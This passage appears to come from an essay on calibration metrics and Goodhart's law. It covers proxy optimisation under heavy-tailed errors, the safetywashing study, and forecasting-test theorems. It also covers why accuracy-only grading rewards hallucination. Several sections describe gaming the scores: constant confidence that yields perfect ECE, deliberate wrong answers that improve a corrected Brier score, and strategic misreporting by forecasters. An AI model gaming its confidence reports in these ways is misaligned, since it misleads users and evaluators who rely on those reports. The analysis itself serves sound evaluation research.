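The error could instead have a heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, the chance that the error exceeds x could be 1/x³ for any x above 1. The error would then exceed 10 once in a thousand cases, while the goal, which is still normal, would exceed 10 less than once in 10²³. A candidate with a proxy score of 12 would almost certainly have a large error, so its score would give almost no information about its goal value.

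Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of each result. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal ends up the same as it would be without selection.

Selection can do harm before it reaches that point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, as in the 1/x³ example. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the average goal value improves at first and then drops sharply. Among the top candidates, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal value, because a candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. With an exponential error, the average overshoot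 is the same whatever the goal value, so the average goal value levels off and does not fall.

For heavy-tailed errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means selecting at least about the top half. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in another of their examples, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm begins only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

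They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change users' tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The best setting scored 56,539 on real satisfaction, while the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure scored 986.

ECE and the Brier score for a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1, but the safety goal can still have a tail. Suppose most models score near zero on a safety scale, and a model that causes a rare disaster scores −1,000. A calibration score between 0 and 1 can't reflect that difference, so the error, M − G, is about 1,000 for the disastrous model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this point about bounded measures in general, but call it speculative because the error in such a case depends on the goal, and their main theorems assume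 that it does not.

### When the error depends on the goal

Assuming that errors are independent of quality is a strong assumption, and some evidence suggests that it fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. One reward model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. If those errors were also independent of quality, harder optimisation should always help. But in earlier experiments, quality fell when researchers optimised too hard for the scores of small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

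In one of their examples, a slight dependence between the error and the goal is enough to limit what selection can achieve. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of the goal, but it is present only when the goal is between −1 and 1. Under strict selection, nearly all the selected cases come from that noisy range, so their average goal can't rise much above 1, however high the threshold. Something similar could happen on a leaderboard that tested strong models on many questions and mediocre ones on few. The lowest measured calibration errors might then belong to mediocre models that scored well by chance.

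Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average goal is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 if they are independent, 0.71 if their covariance is 0.25 and 1 if it is −0.25. The goal keeps growing in all three cases, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected candidates falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error. Without that condition the multiplier can be negative, for example when the error's variance is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, but nobody would have chosen such a proxy because it would have been negatively correlated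 with the goal from the start.

Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, a worse outcome than the independent model allows. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, the reverse of what earlier work found under independence. This is one constructed example, not a general theorem, but it shows that the outcome depends on more than the tails.

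*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit how hard they optimise. It also treats harm as the plausible default under strong optimisation. Ignorance alone doesn't support that, because not knowing how the error behaves is no evidence that it behaves badly. The weaker claim, that the breaking point can't be located in advance, is convincing. A developer whose safety record improved as ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.05 can't infer that it will improve again as ECE falls to 0.01. The developer can, however, check a quantity that nobody optimised, such as the losses on new cases when users act on every answer above a confidence threshold.

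### Can a calibrated learner correct itself?

Calibration has also been proposed as a remedy for Goodhart's law. Suppose a learner estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. If options it rated 0.95 have turned out to be worth 0.6 on average, a calibrated learner will lower its estimates for later options with that rating. It would then prefer an option rated 0.9, if its past estimates in that range were accurate. The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that this goes a long way towards solving the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because a learner can't keep accepting such estimates after seeing many of them prove too high.

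Sometimes the correction improves the choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, true values are normal with variance 1, and each score is the true value plus or minus 10, with equal odds. A score of 9 almost certainly comes from a true value of −1 and a score of −7.5 from a true value of 2.5, because the alternatives, 19 and −17.5, are far too extreme for that distribution. Someone who knows how the scores arise will therefore prefer the option that scored −7.5. But in the earlier case, with two normal distributions of equal variance, the correction only halves every score. The order stays the same, so the chooser avoids disappointment but makes the same choice.

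The remedy helps less with the other forms. A learner becomes calibrated by seeing many outcomes, and it has seen few or none for the extreme options that strong optimisation finds. It could rely on prior assumptions, but standard guarantees for Bayesian learning (revising probabilities as evidence arrives) generally require that one of the hypotheses it considers be true. The essay's author once claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but withdrew the claim partly for this reason. The learner also has to observe the goal to correct its estimates of it. Rainfall is easy to observe, but people usually use a proxy because they can't easily observe the goal.

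Another response is to optimise less. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilisation, which picks at random from the best fraction f of a set of options that are trustworthy on average. If the average error across the set is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f. With c = 0.01 and f = 0.1, the limit is 0.1. The method requires such a set and a known c, and it does not determine how much risk to accept.

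### The safetywashing study

The theory concerns what happens when people optimise a proxy, but a simpler problem can arise before that if the score measures something other than calibration. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety tests measure safety or general ability. The title means presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

They built a capability score from twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which they gave to 26 chat models and 27 base models. They rescaled the scores on each test to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counted for more because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most across the models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The listed chat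 models ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues computed each safety test's Spearman correlation with this score, reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 100% when they are identical. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

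Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked ability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with ability. Some properties got worse as ability rose. For example, resistance to sycophancy (repeating a user's opinion back) had a correlation of −66.8% with ability.

For calibration, each score was compared with accuracy on the same test instead of with the capability score. The language models answered MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 44 image models classified ImageNet photographs.

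| Measure | Chat models | Base models | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Ranking models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but ranking them by RMS calibration error did not. The results were similar on two other question sets and when the temperature was adjusted. Ren and colleagues also found that the chat models were worse calibrated than the base models, with an RMS error 11.5% higher on average. This agrees with the later finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that instruction-tuning damages calibration.

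A model can have a lower calibration error than another but a worse Brier score, because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. Consider a model that is 60% accurate and reports 0.6 on every answer. Its calibration term is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is 90% accurate but reports 0.99 on every answer. Its calibration term is 0.09² = 0.008 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.098. The second model is overconfident and has an RMS calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0 for the first, yet its Brier score is much better. This would be true even if it reported 1 every time, because its Brier score would rise only to 0.10.

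A better Brier score still has some value, since the 90% accurate model makes fewer mistakes. But it is misleading for a developer to train a larger model, see the Brier score improve and announce progress on calibration. More capable models can also be more dangerous in other ways. Ability had correlations of between −81% and −88% with scores on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where a higher score meant less of that knowledge. So a model can have a better Brier score than its predecessor and still be more hazardous overall.

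### What the correlations leave out

In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), nostalgebraist pointed out that a correlation does not show how much a score changes. If every model scores between 0.80 and 0.81 on a safety test, nobody can advertise a more capable model as a great advance in safety, even if the ranking closely follows ability. The commenter suggested reporting how much scores vary between models, or the slope of the regression line, which shows how far the safety score rises with ability. Co-author adamk largely agreed and said the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for all the tests.

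Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the models that happened to exist. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. Someone could also make a test look independent of capability by choosing which models to include. adamk replied that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that making models larger will not solve.

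Calibration error depends heavily on the choice of test, and on very hard questions RMS calibration error can track ability too. If a model always reports 0.9 confidence and its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, its calibration error falls from 0.8 to 0.4, although it has learned nothing about its own limits. This may account for much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, where calibration error has fallen as accuracy has risen.

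Two studies from 2026 support both the original concern and the objections, although they concern other kinds of safety test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16, although the figure had been 0.85 among the first nine models. The link to ability therefore depended on the metric, as it does with calibration, and on which models were tested.

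*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests. Model rankings on tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a similar pattern for one part of BBQ, which had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

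Even a reliably low correlation with ability does not show that a metric is good, as Ren and colleagues say. Random numbers would have no correlation with ability and measure nothing. A rank correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. The 20.1% correlation for RMS calibration error is evidence that the metric measured something other than accuracy among those models, but it does not show that a low value helps anyone catch errors.

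### Choosing between the two scores

The Brier score rewards a model both for reporting its confidence honestly and for separating right answers from wrong ones, but differences in the score between models mostly reflect ability. RMS calibration error measures calibration alone, but a developer can bring it close to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy, which doesn't help users tell which answers are right.

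Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, because accuracy then stays about the same. They still recommend RMS calibration error both for these comparisons and for comparisons across models. This is partly because, they say, researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a test becomes popular, as happened in research on corrupted images.

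The recommendation is sound when the score is used to describe models that nobody has tuned to it, but much weaker when the score is a target for optimisation. The forum post says that the study focused on "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to improve on, and Goodhart's law applies under these conditions. The correlations came from models as their developers had released them, so they can't show how a model's confidences would change if its developers trained it to lower RMS calibration error.

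A natural compromise is to correct the Brier score for accuracy. A model with accuracy p that reports p on every answer has a Brier score of p(1 − p), so subtracting that amount shows how much better or worse the model's actual confidences do. The 60% model in the example then scores 0, and the overconfident 90% model scores 0.008, slightly worse than if it had reported its overall accuracy on every answer.

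This difference would be easy to exploit. A model that is 90% accurate and reports 0.9 confidence in every answer also scores 0. If it deliberately answered 40 of every 100 questions wrongly, with zero confidence, its accuracy would drop to 54%. Its Brier score would drop to 0.054, because a wrong answer with zero confidence adds nothing. The baseline would rise to 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248, so the corrected score would improve from 0 to −0.194, although the model would be far less useful.

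## Can a model look calibrated while knowing little?

A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every answer gets a perfect ECE, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models give the same answers to 200 questions and get 140 (70%) right. Both get 95% of the easier half right and 45% of the harder half. The constant model reports 0.7 on everything, while the two-level model reports 0.99 on the easier half and 0.40 on the harder half. The last row of the table assumes that a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses 3, and the user acts only when confidence is above 0.75.

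| | Constant model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.045 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total gain | 0 | 80 |

The constant model has the best ECE, although its confidence carries no information about individual answers. Sometimes it is also the better model to use. If a wrong answer loses 50, the threshold for acting rises to 0.98. A user of the two-level model then acts on its 100 easier answers, gaining 95 and losing 250, whereas a user of the constant model doesn't act and loses nothing. For most moderate losses, though, the two-level model is more useful.

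A low ECE guarantees a limit on how much a user can lose by trusting a model's probabilities, but only compared with others who see the same probabilities. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens 75% of the time, and a visible signal predicts it exactly. A constant forecast of 0.75 has an ECE of zero, and nobody who sees only that forecast can improve on it, but anyone who looked at the signal would never be wrong.

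### Calibration without knowledge

The constant model is calibrated only if the confidence it reports equals its accuracy, so setting that confidence requires knowing the accuracy. Foster and Vohra's 1998 theorem shows that a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can be calibrated without this knowledge.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) describes the setting as a game. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain, and an opponent called the rainmaker decides whether it rains. The rainmaker remembers all past weather and forecasts and may be trying to make the forecaster look bad. The forecaster knows nothing about how the rainmaker decides.

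If a fixed rule determined each forecast from the past, the rainmaker could work out the forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The observed frequency of rain would then be 100% for forecasts below 50% and 0% for all others, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with the result that no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence. Foster and Vohra avoided the problem by having the forecaster pick each forecast at random, with odds that depend on the past. The rainmaker may know these odds but can't know which forecast will be picked.

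Their theorem is that some random strategy makes the expected calibration error as small as one likes, given enough days, whatever the weather. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 0.1 and a million for 0.01. His proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could calculate each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error. Over T days, chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. The total is at most 1/N.
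2. With a fixed number of days, N possible forecasts and two kinds of weather, this is a finite game whose score is the calibration error.
3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which the players may randomise. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the rainmaker, then it has a single strategy that is good against all of them.

The third step is the surprising one, because the inference is invalid in ordinary logic. As Hart puts it, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. Several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report. The minimax proof shows only that a strategy exists, but other researchers have since constructed simple ones.

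The theorem shows only that calibration is not enough to distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who does not. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities is calibrated, but poor forecasts can be calibrated too. If rainy and dry days simply alternate, a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while anyone who noticed the pattern would score 0. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) points out that forecasts produced strategically may stay far from the true probabilities.

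### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

In 2003 Sandroni proved that no test on a fixed amount of data can catch an ignorant forecaster if the tester assumes nothing about how the data arise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) explains the result with a tester, Alice, and a supposed expert, Bob. If Alice's test gives someone who knows the process behind the data at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever that process is, then an ignorant Bob has a random strategy that passes about 95% of the time on any data. Because Bob could pass against any process he knew by announcing it, the minimax theorem again implies that a single random strategy works against every process.

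Threatening Bob with a penalty does not help. If he gets 1 for giving forecasts, loses 10 for failing the test, and has a strategy that passes 99% of the time, he expects to gain 0.9 and will accept the offer. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) cites a 2007 result of Olszewski and Sandroni that, when expertise means knowing which model is correct, no contract exists that every informed expert would accept and an uninformed one would reject.

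More data does not prevent manipulation either. In 2008 Shmaya extended the theorem to endless data, for tests that look only at the outcomes and the forecasts Bob actually made. Calibration tests are of this kind. Olszewski and Sandroni's test resists manipulation by requiring Bob to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after events that never happen. The true theory passes with certainty, and every random strategy for picking theories fails on some sequences of outcomes. Those sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but, as Sandroni and Shmaya say of this kind of guarantee, that doesn't establish any probability of catching an ignorant expert.

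Alice can also guard against an ignorant Bob by making an assumption about the data. Sandroni and Shmaya assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated flips of a coin of unknown bias. They construct a test that an ignorant Bob cannot be sure of passing, but it needs infinite data. With finite data, he can still pass.

With a stronger assumption, even a finite test can work. Suppose Alice knows that the data are flips of one coin, and an expert has to name the coin's bias in advance. If she flips it 10,000 times and allows an error of 0.05, someone who knows the bias will almost certainly pass, while an ignorant Bob cannot guarantee himself much better than a one in ten chance of passing. The test works because it excludes experts who honestly say they are unsure of the bias. If it had to pass them too, an ignorant expert could pass by imitating them. *Merging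 and testing opinions* (2014) similarly finds that the conditions that allow a tester to discredit strategic experts are closely connected to those under which Bayesian learning leads to accurate opinions.

### When the truth scores worse

Calibration measures can also reward an informed forecaster for hiding what it knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities minimises its expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. The paper also requires a measure to be complete, meaning that the average error of correct forecasts shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and sound, meaning that the average error of systematically wrong forecasts does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because it stays at 0.25 for correct forecasts of a fair coin.

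The main example repeats a block of three days. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster announces a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of rain. Over 300 days, the number of wet coin days will typically differ from 50 by about 4, so the ECE will be about 4/300 = 0.013. A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the first day is wet, it announces 50% again on the second day, which is always dry. If the first day is dry, it announces 50% again on the third day, which is always wet. It therefore rains on exactly half of the days with a 50% forecast, and the ECE is zero. But the strategy replaces one certain, correct forecast in every block with 50%, so the Brier score is 0.167, double the honest forecaster's 0.083.

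Forecasters can lower their measured calibration error by misreporting, even when all the forecasts are due before any outcome appears. In an example adapted from *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 patients have true risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten bins, a doctor who reports every true risk will have an ECE of about 0.03, because of chance variation among the 100 patients in each bin. A doctor who reports 0.5 for everyone will have an ECE of about 0.01, because all 1,000 patients fall in one bin. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves more generally that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, its binned variants and several newer measures, including distance from calibration.

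### Truthful calibration measures

Haghtalab and colleagues address this problem for forecasts made in sequence by computing the calibration error on a random subset of the days. A forecaster that doesn't know which days will count cannot adjust its later forecasts to cancel earlier errors that arose by chance. Under their measure, honest forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

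Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness for forecasts made all at once, provided the outcomes are independent. Their averaged two-bin error (ATB) divides the forecasts at a boundary q and averages over all values of q from 0 to 1:

ATB = average over q of (1/T²) × [(Σ below q of (r − y))² + (Σ at or above q of (r − y))²],

where r is a forecast, y is its outcome as 1 or 0, and T is the number of forecasts.

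The measure is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If every forecast equals the true probability p, the expected squared total in a bin is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in it. The two bins together therefore have the same expected total wherever the boundary falls, and a forecaster gains nothing by moving cases from one bin to the other. For any forecasts,

expected ATB = (ATB with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ p(1 − p).

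The first term is zero for honest forecasts, and the second does not depend on the forecasts. Ordinary binned errors lack this property because they average within each bin, which makes the error look lower when bins are large.

Lu and colleagues extended the method to classifiers with many classes. To apply it to only the confidence in the top answer, they had to add a small penalty for wrong answers, equal to the error rate divided by the number of cases. Without this penalty, a model could lower its expected error by naming a class other than the most likely one.

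*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when forecasts are made in sequence, even if the outcomes are independent. Imagine ten days on which a fair coin decides whether it rains, then ten days of certain rain. Once in 1,024 times, all ten coin days are dry. An honest forecaster then switches from 50% to 100%, and the record shows no rain on any of the days forecast at 50%. A forecaster who keeps announcing 50% has a perfectly calibrated record, because it rained on half of the twenty days. The honest forecaster does worse only in such rare cases, and Gokul and colleagues construct a complete and sound measure under which the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

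Usefulness for decisions is a harder requirement. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, consider measures that limit how much worse off users can be if they trust the forecasts instead of acting on the average rate. They prove that such a measure, if complete, can heavily penalise honest forecasts. This conflict between usefulness and honesty largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, as they plausibly would in practice.

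A truthful measure can still give a better score to a model that knows little. If questions come at random from the two halves in the opening example, the constant model's expected ATB is 0.21/T, while the two-level model's is about 0.149/T + 0.0006. The constant model therefore scores better on any test with more than about 100 questions. The benefit from knowing more shrinks as the test grows, but the penalty for reporting 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 0.40 instead of 0.45 does not. Truthfulness means only that reporting the exact probabilities gives the best expected score. If the two-level model reported 0.95 and 0.45, it would have the lower expected error on a test of any size.

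### What carries over to a fixed network

Foster and Vohra's strategy requires feedback on each outcome before the next forecast. A network with fixed weights gets no such feedback on a fixed test set, so their theorem does not apply to it. But its developers don't need the theorem if they have labelled data from the same source as the test set, because they can measure the network's accuracy on those data and use it as the confidence for every test answer.

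*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) applied recalibration methods to a popular vision transformer, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs to fit each method and 40,000 to test it. One of the methods, mean replacement, gives every predicted class the same confidence and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

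| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement had by far the lowest ECE and changed no answers, so it would have ranked as the best method in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers, including studies of ensembles and early work on language models, reported little besides these two metrics, though they do not dispute those papers' findings.

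The log loss in the table somewhat overstates the harm done by constant confidence. Mean replacement spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, so when it gets an image wrong, the correct class has a probability of only about 0.00015. Those images account for nine-tenths of the method's log loss. A version that preserved the relative probabilities of the other classes would probably have a lower log loss, but its confidence would still have an AUROC of 0.5 and be no help in deciding which images to check.

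The theorems about experts are less worrying when applied to networks. Alice has to pass an honest expert who forecasts 50% every day because the chance of rain really is 50%, so she cannot require the forecasts to separate wet days from dry ones. Someone testing a network on photographs knows that most of them have a definite correct label, and can therefore require high accuracy and a high AUROC on hidden labels. A network that has learned nothing about photographs cannot pass that test.

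The results on truthfulness carry over most directly to neural networks, because Hartline and colleagues and Lu and colleagues study forecasts made all at once on a sample of independent cases. If developers save many versions of a network during training and release the one with the lowest ECE, their selection favours versions with coarser confidences, even if no version intends to misreport. The doctor who reports 0.5 for everyone gets a better score in the same way. The advantage of coarser confidences is about as large as the sampling bias in ECE, so it matters mainly when the versions are already well calibrated.

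Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with nine image classifiers, saving versions throughout training and applying temperature scaling to each. They trained one of these designs 40 times. For that design, changing the number of bins reversed the relation between ordinary calibration error and accuracy, so more accurate versions could look less calibrated. With the truthful measures, more accurate versions had lower errors regardless of the number of bins.

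The drawback of this stability is that a truthful measure applied to well-calibrated models will tend to rank them by accuracy. For a calibrated model, the expected truthful error equals a proper score, such as the Brier score, divided by the number of cases, and Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score ranks models almost exactly by accuracy. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking guarantees may fail for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because such models can be badly miscalibrated.

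### Reporting calibration with a loss

Chidambaram and Ge propose that researchers report a calibration error together with the loss it belongs to. Their method uses the identity

loss = calibration error + sharpness gap.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and lower is better for both. In the opening example, the constant model scores 0 + 0.21 and the two-level model scores 0.002 + 0.148. The constant model is therefore better calibrated by only 0.002, while its refinement term is worse by 0.062.

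The calibration error should come from the same loss, so for the Brier score it should use squared gaps. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, does not match any loss in the family they study, which includes the Brier score and the log loss. They also add a band around the curve in the reliability diagram to show the sharpness gap at each level of confidence, and a second curve to show how often the model uses that level. For mean replacement, the diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal, with a very wide band.

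The loss has to cover all the classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes always picks a wrong one and gives it a probability just above 0.001. Its Brier score is about 0.000001, which looks nearly perfect, if the score considers only whether the top answer was right, but about 1 over all the classes. Open-ended questions to a language model have no list of classes, so researchers usually have only the narrower score. A model trained on that score alone could learn to give wrong answers with almost no confidence, so researchers must report accuracy alongside it.

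Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest pairing a calibration measure with a simpler one, confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the share of a model's total confidence that goes to correct answers. The constant model scores 0.70, the same as its plain accuracy, and the two-level model scores 0.81. The measure would be useless alone because it rewards exaggeration. If the two-level model reported a confidence of 1 on the easier questions and 0 on the harder ones, its score would rise to 0.95.

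Joint reporting works best for comparing ways of setting a single network's confidence, because the network's answers stay the same. Comparing networks of different accuracy also requires the AUROC or a risk–coverage curve. Researchers could also include mean replacement as a baseline in every comparison, since it takes one line of code. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, histogram binning reduced the ECE to little more than half that of the original network, but its Brier score was only slightly better than that of mean replacement (0.272 against 0.275).

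## How do accuracy scores and human approval make models overconfident?

A model can become overconfident without anyone intending it. Developers train and select language models mainly for right answers and for answers that people like, and both goals can reward a definite answer where "I don't know" would be more honest. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examine how the pursuit of right answers affects hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. When they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion.

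### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while abstaining always scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. In the earlier decision rule, this sets the loss from a wrong answer to zero, so the threshold for answering is also zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday but has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses "September 10".

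Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, so it had been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, and declining had lowered its accuracy score.

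Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common this kind of grading is. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

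Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that wrong answers given with 0% confidence don't raise it. Such answers would still mislead users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

The argument shows which behaviour scores best, but not how strongly leaderboards shape training. Kalai and colleagues claim that developers in effect optimise leaderboard scores whenever they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

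### Why pretraining produces false statements

Some hallucinations arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and nobody has yet graded its answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will tend to generate falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true. They do this by relating the task of generating valid responses to the easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid responses drawn from the training text and the other half are wrong responses chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/e, where e is the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has. The theorem is

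error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − v/e − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and v is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/e threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. A wrong response above the threshold adds at most 1/(2e) to its prompt's misclassification rate, but the model generates it with probability more than 1/e, at least twice as much. The other kind is a valid response below the threshold. If δ is zero, the model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid responses can account for at most v/e of this probability, so the rest must go to wrong ones.

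For example, suppose a model has learned the birthdays of half the people users ask about but has never seen the rest. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", but the training text always gives the date. A model that imitates this text will spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates for an unfamiliar person. It will almost always be wrong about these people, so its error rate across all questions will be 49.9%. When used to classify responses as valid or wrong, the model misclassifies the right dates of unfamiliar people, which are a quarter of the test items. The theorem therefore requires an error rate of at least 2 × 0.25 − 2/364 = 49.5%.

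Under a further theorem, a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them often. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the fraction of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new.

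The bound is nearly the best possible, because a learner that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest is calibrated and has an error rate close to the bound. But the bound is only a minimum, and other causes can add to the error rate. For example, models often invent book and article references, although most real references appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

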